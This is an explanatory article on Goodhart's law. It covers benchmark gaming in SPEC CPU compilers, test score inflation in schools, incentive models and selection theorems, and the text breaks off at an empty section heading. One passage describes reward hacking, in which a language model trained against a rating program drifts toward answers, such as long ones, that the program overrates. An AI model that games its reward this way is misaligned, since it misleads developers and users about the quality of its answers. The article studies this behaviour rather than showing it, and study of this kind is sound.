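# What happens when one benchmark becomes the target: evidence from computers, software and schools

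## Benchmarks, the qualities they stand for, and Goodhart's law

A benchmark is a standard test or set of tasks that yields a score for comparing systems, people or organisations. Computer makers run standard programs to compare processors, and school authorities set common exams to compare schools. People who read the scores want to know how fast a machine will do its owner's work or how much a pupil has learned, which are broader qualities that they cannot easily measure. Once sales, jobs or reputations depend on the score, engineers and teachers work to raise it, and it can rise without much change in those qualities.

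One example comes from compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions that a processor can run. A good compiler makes most programs faster. In February 2024 the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that publishes computer benchmarks, attached a note to more than 2,000 published results from its SPEC CPU 2017 suite. According to the note, reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), Intel's compiler contained a transformation that relied on advance knowledge of one test program's code and data and had little application elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* relayed an estimate that this could raise the overall integer score by 9%. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared two servers with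 nearly identical processor cores. The newer server, which had a higher clock speed and a compiler without the transformation, was faster on nine of the ten test programs and slower only on the one that the older compiler had targeted.

In schools, the equivalent is a class that has mastered last year's exam questions and little else. Pythagoras's theorem relates the three sides of a right-angled triangle, and exam writers often choose triangles whose sides are whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, the testing specialist Koretz (2015) cites a preparation book for the Massachusetts state exams that suggested memorising the most common of these sets. A pupil who does so will get the question right whenever the 3-4-5 triangle comes up, but may be stuck when the short sides are 4 and 7.

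### How much of a gain is real

The *underlying quality* is the larger thing a benchmark stands for, and the score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in its place. *Stakes* are whatever depends on the score, such as pay, sales, the closure of a school or a reputation. In *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, a handbook chapter on American schools, Ho and Polikoff (2025) write that how high the stakes are depends on what the consequence is, whom it affects and how much the score counts in the decision. Koretz cares less about formal penalties than about whether teachers feel substantial pressure. He points out that the first study to find inflated scores, in 1991, took place in a district where teachers felt that pressure but faced none of the tangible sanctions that later became common.

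Computer vendors use benchmark results widely in their marketing, and the pressure to score well starts long before a product goes on sale. SPEC (2020) explained in the rules for its suite that chip companies set estimated scores at the start of a new design and track them through years of development.

Researchers check whether a gain on a benchmark is real by looking for a *second test*, an independent measure of the same quality that nobody had an incentive to raise. *Transfer* is the extent to which the gain also appears on a second test or in real use. *Score inflation* is the part of the gain that does not transfer.

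Different tests have different scales, so analysts first convert each gain into standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. To calculate it, take each pupil's distance from the average, square it, average the squares and take the square root. Where scores follow the usual bell curve, about two thirds of pupils lie within one standard deviation of the average. Inflation is then a subtraction:

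$$\text{inflation} = \frac{\text{gain on the targeted test}}{\text{its standard deviation}} - \frac{\text{gain on the second test}}{\text{its standard deviation}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average on a state exam rises from 250 to 265, a gain of 0.5 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 30. Over the same years, the average on a second test rises from 200 to 204, a gain of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 20. The gain on the state exam is then inflated by 0.3 standard deviations, and 40% of it transferred to the second test. The average pupil now seems to stand above 69% of the original group on the state exam, but above only 58% on the second test.

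The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the second test. Any exam covers only a sample of a subject, so a real gain on one exam should also appear on another that supports similar conclusions. But gains on two exams can also differ for reasons other than inflation, for instance because one exam follows the curriculum more closely. Koretz concedes that most studies cannot separate these causes, but argues that a large enough gap still makes inflation likely. The subtraction can also understate inflation, which gets less attention. If both exams use the same multiple-choice format, tricks for eliminating wrong answers will raise scores on both.

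Computer benchmarks usually have no population of test-takers whose spread of scores could be used to measure gains, so engineers compare percentage speed-ups on the benchmark and on other programs.

### Five ways to raise a score

Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, classified the ways teachers prepare pupils for a test by their likely effect on the meaning of the gains. At one end are the responses that supporters of test-based accountability hope for: more teaching time, harder work and better methods. At the other end is cheating, with reallocation and coaching in between. The scheme also applies to computing if one treats the hoped-for responses as one category and adds selection, which changes the score without changing anybody's performance.

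| Way of raising the score | In computing | In a school |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Engineers speed up a processor's access to memory, and most programs run faster | A teacher finds a clearer way to explain fractions, and pupils do better on any fractions test |
| Reallocation: moving effort from what the benchmark leaves out to what it covers | A compiler team works on the kinds of code in the suite and puts off the rest | Teachers give tested topics the hours that untested topics used to have |
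| Coaching: exploiting incidental features of the test | A compiler team fits a transformation to one test program's code and data | Pupils memorise the 3-4-5 triangle |
| Selection: choosing who or what takes the test, or which results to report | A vendor runs a test twenty times and publishes the fastest run | A school keeps its weakest pupils out of the exam |
| Manipulation: breaking the test's rules | A graphics driver detects the benchmark and skips part of the work | A teacher corrects the answer sheets after the pupils have left |

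Reallocation is the hardest of these to judge, because the pupils do know the tested topics. The mistake is to conclude that they know the rest of the subject equally well. Coaching can make scores misleading even about the tested topics, since a coached pupil's correct answer about the 3-4-5 triangle is poor evidence that the pupil understands Pythagoras's theorem.

Some educators deny that reallocation is a problem. In Education Week (2008), Koretz described a school leader who argued that teaching to the state test did no harm because the test measured important knowledge and skills. Koretz called this nonsense: "Alignment is just reallocation by another name." He agrees, though, that lessons should concentrate on what matters most, and he considers some reallocation desirable. Whether reallocation inflates scores depends on how important the neglected material was. A teacher who replaces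 a trivial topic with a central one may raise both the score and the underlying quality.

The line between coaching and manipulation depends on who writes the rules. SPEC's rules for its 2017 suite required an optimisation to improve performance for a class of programs larger than the suite itself, but SPEC acknowledged that general and targeted optimisations are sometimes hard to tell apart. The rules for the successor suite, SPEC CPU 2026, are more explicit. They ban "benchmark specials", which are optimisations tuned so narrowly to a benchmark that they do not reasonably apply to independent real programs. The line is also unclear in schools. Education Next's *Cheating to the Test* counts even subtle coaching of pupils as cheating by educators, while Koretz treats coaching and cheating separately. Counts of cheating are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which acts were included.

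### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The phrases people usually quote when a target goes wrong come from three authors, and the earliest came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, many central banks adopted targets for the quantity of money to help control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. Looking back in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a regularity seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

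Goodhart meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", and the evidence behind it was thin. He acknowledged that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened the relationships anyway. Also, if a bank picks the measure with the best past record out of several, part of that record is probably luck, so the measure will tend to perform worse afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour. Goodhart was still using the line three decades later, in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy* (2006), to examine the European Central Bank's strategy.

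The American psychologist Donald Campbell had presented a version of his argument in Hungary in May 1974, a year before the Sydney conference. In the published paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it should monitor. One of his examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, in many cases probably ones he had not committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate, but the courts then punished the wrong man for some burglaries and gave him too light a sentence for the one he did commit.

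Campbell qualified his claim about achievement tests more carefully than people who use it do. He thought such tests may well be valuable indicators when teachers aim at general competence. But when scores become the goal of teaching, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and distort education as well. His clearest case came from Texarkana, where the schools paid outside contractors according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test, and defended this by arguing that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it predominantly anecdotal, and he claimed only that his law held in "at least" the United States.

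Most people now quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997) is about the auditing of British universities and draws on Keith Hoskin, who had restated Goodhart's law in general terms a year earlier. One of her examples is the upper second-class degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

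These three claims differ, and any of them can hold without the others. Goodhart's is about a statistical regularity that breaks down, Campbell's is about a social process that people corrupt, and Strathern's is about a measure that stops being useful. Intel's transformation weakened the link between one program's speed and the speed of other programs, but nothing in the published record suggests that it made any customer's computer slower. Likewise, if every student earned an upper second by learning more, the degree class would stop separating students even though the teaching had worked. Strathern's sentence is the most absolute of the three. Goodhart wrote "tend to", which allows for a score that loses only some of its information.

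Testing specialists had seen the danger even earlier. Koretz quotes a 1951 warning from E. F. Lindquist, one of the founders of standardised achievement testing, that widespread and continued use of a test would itself weaken the correlation between its scores and the abilities they stood for.

### Why a single score matters

When rewards depend on a single score, anything the score omits goes unrewarded. Every score omits something, because no exam can cover a whole subject and no benchmark suite can contain every program people run. In *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, an interview with Eduwonkette (2008), Koretz compared an achievement test to a political poll, which uses a small sample to represent a large population. This method works well while little depends on the result. To extend his comparison, a poll would stop working if the campaigns learned which thousand voters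 the pollster would call, since they could win over those voters and ignore everybody else. Koretz says that people can likewise inflate test scores only if they can predict something about the coming test's content, format, style or scoring.

A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how far apart the two quantities can move. A course has ten equally important topics, and the exam predictably covers four of them, so teachers shift their lessons toward those four. Mastery rises by 10 percentage points on each tested topic and falls by 5 points on each of the others. The exam score rises by 10 points, while mastery of the whole course rises by 1. This happens even though nobody cheated and every exam question was worth asking. Economists have built formal models of this shift in effort.

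Choosing a better test does not by itself remove the problem. Koretz noted that some of the most serious score inflation in the research literature came from Kentucky, whose testing programme followed explicit standards. But leaving something out of a test does not always do harm. Faster memory helps programs inside and outside the suite, and a pupil who learns to read well for an exam can also read a novel. A rise in the score is not enough to distinguish these cases from the harmful ones.

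Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a gain on a benchmark transfers to other tasks. An experimenter can reward one score and measure another. Altered answer sheets prove that part of a gain was false but don't show whether the rest was real. Interviews with teachers or engineers show where effort went, but seldom how much pupils learned or how much faster other programs ran. Koretz, borrowing a phrase from Audrey Qualls, writes that real gains require pupils to perform well when they meet "unfamiliar particulars". For a processor, these are the programs its buyers will run.

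## Theory: how rewarding one score redirects effort

Economists treat a target as a problem between a *principal*, such as an employer or a school authority, and an *agent*, such as an engineer or a teacher, who does the work. In their classic model, the agent chooses only how hard to work, and the principal pays for output. Because output depends partly on luck, tying pay closely to it makes the agent work harder but also makes the agent's income less certain. The agent has only one duty, so the model cannot show an agent neglecting one duty for another. Gibbons (2001) admitted in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* that the model could not express even the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 essay, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

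### Several tasks, one agent

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who has several tasks. It begins with an American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to teach the basic skills tested on standardised exams.

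In the multitask model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task and bears a personal cost that depends on all the efforts combined. The efforts benefit the principal and produce measurements with random error, though some tasks may leave nothing to measure. The principal pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each unit measured, and the agent adds effort to a task until the personal cost of a little more equals the pay it brings. Agents may enjoy some of the work, so a fixed wage does not reduce effort to zero.

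Suppose a teacher has two tasks: basic skills (task 1), which a test measures with some error, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which nobody can measure. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate to pay per unit of test score is

$$b=\frac{B_1-B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task. The teacher's dislike of risk is $r$ and the variance of the test's error is $\sigma^2$, so a noisier test should carry a weaker reward, as in the classic model. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. The new term, $C_{12}$, measures how much more burdensome extra effort on one task becomes as the teacher does more of the other. When it is positive, the tasks compete, and the reward for basic skills should be smaller because it draws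 effort away from higher-order thinking. If they compete strongly enough, the best rate is zero or even negative. When $C_{12}$ is negative, each task makes the other easier, and the reward should be larger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assumed that all the builder's effort comes out of one pool and that the job is worthless without some of the unmeasured care. The best contract then contains no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder does not mind risk, because any bonus would shift all the effort to meeting the deadline. They used this result to explain why deadline clauses are rare in home renovation and common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily. They acknowledged another plausible explanation,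 that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the deadline.

Some evidence from American electronics firms fits the theory. Studies by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that where individual sales were hard to measure, firms tended to employ their own salespeople rather than hire independent agents on commission. This is a pattern across firms, though, and nobody experimentally varied how hard sales were to measure.

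The model also suggests remedies other than weaker rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a principal with two agents should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, so that a strong reward for the first does not divert the second's effort from unmeasured work. Similarly, Chaigneau (2026) found that a firm can strongly reward the well-measured side of a job if it appoints managers who care about the poorly measured side, because they will still put effort into it.

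### The angle between score and value

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Risk is the random error of the classic model. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the score and what has value. Gibbons worked through the simple geometry of distortion, drawing on an earlier paper by Baker.

For each task, write down how much one unit of effort adds to value, and call the list $f$. Then write down how much the same unit adds to the score, and call that list $g$. With two tasks, each list is an arrow on a sheet of paper, and $\theta$ is the angle between the arrows. If the agent does not mind risk, has no motive apart from pay, and finds the tasks equally costly and independent of one another, the best reward per unit of score is

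$$b^*=\frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta$$

The ratio of the arrows' lengths affects only the size of the reward per point, which must be smaller for a score that runs to 1,000 than for one that runs to 10. Distortion depends on the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case rewarding the score produces nothing of value. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, showed that under the same assumptions, the square of the cosine is the share of the best possible surplus (value minus cost) that a reward for the score can obtain. At 60 degrees, the share is one quarter.

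A score is therefore not a good target just because it correlates highly with value. Gibbons gives the example of a company's earnings and its share price, which may correlate closely because both rise and fall with the business cycle. But the share price also reflects projects that pay off in later years, and managers paid for this year's earnings have no reason to work on those. The central banks in Goodhart's example also relied on a correlation, observed before anyone had a reason to move the measure.

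### An example with tricks

A small example puts these pieces together. Effort can go to tested work $t$, untested work $u$ or tricks $g$, such as memorising likely answers. Tested and untested work both have value, while tested work and tricks both raise the score:

$$V=t+u,\qquad S=t+g$$

The agent cares about the score in proportion to the stakes, $b$, and cares a little about value for its own sake, so it maximises $bS+0.2V$ minus an effort penalty of $(t^2+u^2+g^2)/2$. Each kind of effort becomes steadily more tiring as the agent does more of it, but does not affect how tiring the other kinds are. The agent increases each kind until the added penalty equals the added benefit, which gives $t=b+0.2$, $u=0.2$ and $g=b$.

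| Stakes $b$ | Tested work | Untested work | Tricks | Score | Value | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.16 |

Moderate stakes are better than none, because without them the agent does too little tested work. They are also better than strong stakes. At $b=1$ value is still rising, but the agent spends a great deal of effort on tricks and does so much tested work that the last unit costs more than it is worth. Value minus cost equals $0.36+0.8b-b^2$, which peaks at $b=0.4$ and is back to its starting level at $b=0.8$, even though the score improves throughout.

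Here the arrows for value, (1, 1, 0), and the score, (1, 0, 1), are 60 degrees apart. The best possible surplus is 1, which takes one unit each of tested and untested work and no tricks. An agent with no interest in value would deliver at most a quarter of that, as in Budde's formula. This agent's small motive to produce value, 0.2, raises that maximum to 0.52.

### When effort comes from one pool

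Untested work never falls in the table because doing more of one thing does not make another harder. For a teacher with a fixed number of lessons, though, more time on one thing leaves less for another. Suppose instead that the cost depends on total effort, $(t+u+g)^2/2$, and that tricks count double in the score, so that $S=t+2g$. An hour is then worth $b+0.2$ to the agent if spent on tested work, 0.2 on untested work and $2b$ on tricks, so the agent spends every hour on whichever is worth most.

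With no stakes ($b=0$), tested and untested work bring the agent the same return, so it is indifferent to how it divides its effort between them. With any positive $b$, it does no untested work. At $b=0.1$ it does only tested work, and score and value are both 0.3. Tricks bring a higher return than tested work when $2b>b+0.2$, or $b>0.2$. A slight increase in $b$ past 0.2 therefore doubles the score from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts value from 0.4 to zero, although the agent's preferences have not changed. At $b=0.3$ the score is 1.2 and value is still zero.

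Real agents rarely switch this completely, because later tricks are usually harder than the first and most teachers refuse some tricks on principle. But the example shows how a reward that worked well at one level can fail at a slightly higher one, and why results when stakes are low don't reliably predict results when stakes are high.

The angle is also less reliable here. In this second example, Budde's squared cosine is one tenth, yet an agent that does not care about value would put all its effort into tricks at any positive stakes and produce nothing useful. Budde showed that when tasks interact, the angle can also make a score look worse than it is. In his example, two tasks make each other easier, but only one has value. A score that counts both equally can obtain three quarters of the best surplus, whereas the simple angle gives one half.

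Tested and untested work can also help each other. A teacher whose pupils have learned to read fluently for an exam needs less time to teach them history from documents. A simpler model without tricks can include this effect if the cost is $(t^2+u^2)/2+k\,tu$. If $k=-0.5$, the two kinds of work help each other, and raising the stakes from 0 to 0.3 increases tested work from 0.4 to 0.8 and untested work from 0.4 to 0.6. If $k=0.5$, they compete, and raising the stakes from 0 to 0.2 reduces untested work from 0.13 to zero. The same reward can therefore enrich or narrow a curriculum, depending on $k$, which differs between subjects and schools.

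### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The multitask model describes an agent who responds to a reward, but a score can also mislead when nobody is responding to one. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

In the *regressional* variant, choosing the highest score means choosing partly for true quality and partly for lucky measurement error. If an engineer tries hundreds of compiler settings on a benchmark and keeps the fastest, some of that setting's lead is timing noise, and the lead will probably shrink on the next run.

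In the *extremal* variant, the relationship between score and quality holds over the ordinary range but fails far outside it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when developers train a language model to produce answers that a second program rates highly. The second program learned to rate answers from a limited set of examples. Early in training, higher ratings go with better answers. Strong training then pushes the model towards unusual answers that the examples hardly covered, where superficial features such as length can largely determine the rating.

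The *causal* variant arises when score and quality are correlated but the score does not cause the quality. Pupils who take algebra early tend to do well in later mathematics, partly because schools choose strong pupils for it. If an authority judges schools by the share of pupils in early algebra, a school can raise that share by enrolling everybody, but enrolment does not give weak pupils the preparation that the strong ones already had.

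In the *adversarial* variant, someone with their own aims knows which score matters. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes answers to statewide tests of basic skills to improve her own performance rating. Officials caught her in 1989. Intel's compiler transformation is also adversarial in this sense, though it broke no law and involved no secret answers. So is the agent's behavior in the multitask model, even when the response is as innocent as spending more lessons on tested topics.

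One case can involve several variants. For example, a vendor that publishes the best of twenty benchmark runs deliberately exploits regressional error. Distinguishing the variants is useful mainly because they need different remedies, since repeating the measurement corrects for luck but not for leaked answers.

### How extreme the error can be

Two papers analyze what happens as selection becomes ever stronger, which is the setting of the regressional variant. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models candidates that each have a true quality $G$ and a score $M=G+\xi$, where $\xi$ is the error. The candidates could be research papers, plans or versions of a program. Someone keeps only the candidates that score above a threshold, then raises the threshold. The outcome depends on the *tails* of the distributions of $G$ and $\xi$, meaning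 how quickly extreme values become rare.

Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), large errors quickly become rare. Fewer than one error in a hundred million is more than six standard deviations from the average. The tail of an exponential distribution thins out more slowly, and a power law has the thickest tail of the three. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's power-law examples, doubling the size of an error makes it only about six times rarer, whatever its original size.

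| True quality | Error in the score | What happens to average quality as the bar rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Evenly spread between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Keeps rising |

The first and last rows are the harmless cases. With normal distributions, the correlation between score and quality among the top candidates shrinks towards zero very slowly, and the selected candidates keep getting better. With exponential error, once the required score is higher than quality alone could reach, how far a candidate exceeds it depends only on luck, so raising it further does not change the mix of good and bad candidates.

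Power-law error is harmful because the larger the error needed to pass, the further it is likely to overshoot. If the bar is 10, a candidate with quality 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and a candidate with quality 1 needs at least 9. With the tail in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example, their expected scores if they pass are about 16.7 and 16.0, so the worse candidate scores higher on average. The harm is limited, however. Very strict selection loses what moderate selection had gained, but average quality falls only to where it would have been with no selection.

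For this kind of error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave a rough rule for how selective to be. A score that correlates 0.99 with quality can safely be used to choose the top 14%, but not a smaller group. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply to quality that has an upper limit. In another example, where quality also followed a power law but had a thinner tail than the error, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million.

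These results assume that error and quality are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a worst case in which error depends on quality. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is thickest where quality is lowest. Stronger selection then makes average quality fall without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied such links more generally. When quality and error are both normal and the bar $m$ is high, the average quality of those who pass is approximately

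$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

where $a$ is the variance of quality, $b$ is now the variance of the error and $c$ is their covariance, which is negative if large errors tend to go with low quality. They proved that quality keeps rising if it varies more than the error does, and called this case "benign". With variances of 1 and 0.25 and no covariance, for example, each extra point of score brings 0.8 points of quality. Their condition is important. If the variances are 1 and 4 and the covariance is −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and higher scores mean lower quality even though both tails are thin. A school where exam tricks vary widely and take the place of learning would look like this, so thin tails offer no protection against the competition for effort in the multitask model.

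They also found an exception to the rule that thicker tails are worse. In this case, quality is exponential, and the error follows a power law whose largest values occur where quality is lowest. Selection then drives quality down to its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner. Majka and El-Mhamdi use the term "strong Goodhart's law" only for such a fall to the minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used it whenever the correlation among top scorers turns negative. By the later definition, the power-law row of the table where quality falls back to the average shows only a weak Goodhart's law.

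In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on these theorems to call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They argue that nobody can write down exactly what people want from such a system, so nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, and they treat the harmful case as a plausible default. Their premise is reasonable, but the theorems do not show that an unknown tail is probably harmful. The argument also applies poorly to schools, where an exam has a maximum mark and the error therefore cannot grow without limit. A second test can also reveal how large the error has become at the scores pupils have reached so far, though not at higher ones.

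### Stakes, pass marks and predictable questions

The tail results assume that candidates do not react to being judged. The multitask model allows them to react, but assumes that they know exactly how each kind of effort affects the score, and usually that the reward rises linearly with the score. Both treat quality as a single number, which for a school means assuming answers to many questions that parents and teachers dispute.

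Within those limits, the multitask model predicts that higher stakes should raise the targeted score more than the score on a second test, and that the gap should widen as stakes grow. It also predicts that strong rewards should work when measured and unmeasured tasks barely compete for effort and there are few ways to game the score. Gibbons cites a car windscreen company that raised output by switching from salaries to pay per windscreen installed. Part of the gain came from harder work and part from the kind of worker the new scheme attracted.

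When a reward depends on a pass mark, effort should concentrate near the mark, because an agent who has already passed or is hopelessly short gains nothing from further effort. Gibbons describes division managers at the food company Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance so that reported earnings grew steadily, at some cost to the firm. In schools the equivalent would be extra attention for pupils just below the pass mark, which can be detected in school records.

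Predictable questions should narrow effort to whatever is on the test, but that is not always bad. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argued that the best policy depends on how hard pupils find learning. Suppose an exam will cover four of a course's ten topics, and knowing a topic that comes up is worth 10 units of effort to a pupil. If nobody knows which four to expect, each topic is worth 4 units on average. A pupil who needs 3 units to learn a topic will learn all ten, and one who needs 6 will learn none. If the school announces the four topics, both pupils will learn only those, which is six fewer for the first pupil and four more for the second. Lazear therefore favoured announcing the content for pupils who find learning hard. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2009), in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision*, supported the other side with a formal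 theory of how vagueness about the reward scheme can reduce gaming.

The theory can't predict how large the effects will be, because that depends on how much effort tricks take, how many points they bring and how much agents care about the work itself, and nobody observes these directly. An experiment can measure the response to one reward in one place, as a trial in Kenyan schools did. But the score alone doesn't show how much of a rise comes from tricks. In the example with separate costs, stakes of 0.4 lift the score from 0.2 to 1.0, and half of the rise comes from tricks. If no tricks were available, stakes of 0.8 would lift the score by the same amount through tested work alone. The score is 1.0 in both cases, but value is 0.8 in the first and 1.2 in the second.

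## Case records: compilers and processors built around benchmark programs

If the multitask model is right, engineers who have to raise one score will look for the easiest way to do it, whether or not it helps their customers. Compilers are a good test of this prediction because a rival's engineers can read the instructions a compiler produced and see what it did to a benchmark program.

### How many run times become one score

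A compiler translates a program from a language such as C or Fortran into a processor's instructions. It also changes the program to make it run faster, which is called optimisation. For example, it may delete a calculation whose result the program never uses, or keep a number in the processor instead of fetching it from memory each time. Users control these optimisations with settings called flags. SPEC distributes its test programs as source code, so testers have to compile them. The scores depend on the compiler and the memory as well as the processor, as SPEC intends.

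Before SPEC existed, vendors advertised their results on small artificial programs such as Dhrystone. Church and Alonso (2024), in *Emerging trends*, recount a talk by John Mashey, an engineer who helped found SPEC. Mashey remembered marketing staff asking engineers to add an instruction to a processor just to make Dhrystone run well. Engineers from competing firms met in a Silicon Valley bar after its owner challenged them to give him a better benchmark. They found they were already testing their machines with many of the same real programs, though with different inputs. SPEC began in 1988. The committee for its current processor suite includes AMD, Arm, IBM, Intel and Nvidia (SPEC, 2026).

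To calculate a score, SPEC's software divides each program's time on a fixed reference machine by its time on the machine under test. In an example from SPEC, a program that plays the board game Othello took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine and 2,956 seconds on another, a ratio of 12.7. Testers run each program three times and use the median, or twice and use the slower run. The software then combines the ratios $r_1, \dots, r_n$ into a geometric mean:

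$$\text{score}=(r_1\,r_2\cdots r_n)^{1/n}$$

SPEC also publishes throughput scores, for which the tester runs many copies of each program at once.

When a benchmark score is a geometric mean, the choice of reference machine does not affect how any two computers compare. But doubling the speed of any one program always raises the score by the same percentage, however fast that program already runs. In a suite of ten programs, each doubling adds about 7%. If a customer runs the ten programs one after another and each takes the same time, making one of them finish instantly would still leave the job taking 90% as long as before. The score has no such limit, so a vendor can raise its score a great deal through one program that is unusually easy to speed up.

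Church and Alonso write that SPEC first proposed two numbers but buyers wanted one. SPEC has always published each program's result next to the average, so readers can check the result for the program that matters to them.

### Dhrystone's 30-character string

*gcc as benchmark?* (Mashey, 1995) began a series of newsgroup posts that are among the best first-hand accounts of benchmark tuning. Mashey worked at the time for Silicon Graphics, which sold workstations, so he knew the practice well but was also writing about competitors. He described how one compiler produced extremely high Dhrystone scores on Intel's i860 processor.

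Dhrystone spends much of its time copying a 30-character string. In C, a program normally copies a string while checking for a marker that shows where it ends, because the length can vary. In Dhrystone, however, the string appears in the source code, so the compiler could find its length in advance. The i860 compiler did the following:

1. It padded the string from 30 bytes to 32.
2. It placed the string and the destination at memory addresses divisible by eight.
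3. It replaced the whole copying routine with four instructions, two that each loaded 16 bytes and two that each stored 16 bytes.

The resulting score was 30–40% higher than Mashey would have expected. If copying took 40% of the run, a score 35% higher would mean that the compiler had removed about two thirds of the copying time. The program still gave correct answers. But real programs copy strings of many lengths, and the string is often unknown at compile time. Mashey had never seen a real program spend 40% of its time copying.

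Dhrystone was a poor guide to performance even when nobody was exploiting it. It called functions about twice as often as typical C programs, which favoured processors with special hardware for function calls, such as SPARC. Ordinary improvements in compilers also made it less reliable. In the mid-1980s, compilers began deleting unused calculations, which removed large parts of small benchmarks. Dhrystone's second version dealt with this problem, and benchmark writers learned to print a result that depended on every calculation.

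SPEC's founders hoped to avoid such problems by using real programs, but these could be misleading too. The founders all agreed that the circuit simulator Spice was an ideal test of floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts). Spice ran their realistic inputs too quickly, so they used a longer one without checking it. That input turned out to use almost entirely integer arithmetic, a mistake about which Mashey commented, "Shame on us".

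### matrix300: a better compiler breaks a benchmark

SPEC's first suite, released in 1989, included matrix300, a program that multiplies large tables of numbers. SPEC chose it to make heavy demands on a computer's memory. A processor can fetch data much faster from its cache, a small, fast memory, than from the larger main memory.

Multiplying two tables of 300 rows and 300 columns uses each number 300 times. At eight bytes per number, each table takes 720 kilobytes, and Mashey recalled that even a 128-kilobyte cache seemed huge at the time. A straightforward program therefore keeps having to fetch numbers again after they have dropped out of the cache.

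*Cache blocking* reorders the work. The compiler divides the tables into tiles that fit in the cache, and the program does all it can with a few tiles before moving on. Three tiles of 50 by 50 numbers take up 60 kilobytes. The program can then use each number 50 times per fetch, when before it might have fetched the number for each use.

A textbook figure reproduced in the course notes *SPEC Benchmarks* compares two compilers on the same IBM workstation. One used blocking, which reorders a calculation to work on pieces of data small enough to fit in the cache. This cut cache misses, which force the processor to go to main memory, from a high rate to almost none. Blocking greatly raised the result for the SPEC program matrix300 and also helped nasa7, a SPEC program built around small numerical routines. Because matrix300 no longer tested memory much, SPEC left it out of the 1992 suite.

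Mashey counted this as real progress, because blocking was an important general technique that would help many other programs that work on large tables. The benchmark was just too easy to transform. He had a good case, but for the IBM result the testers passed special flags to the compiler for matrix300 and nasa7 that they did not use for the other programs. The gain also raised the average score, but a customer who never multiplied large tables would have seen none of it, so the score exaggerated what most buyers would get from blocking.

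### eqntott: a few lines worth a fifth of the score

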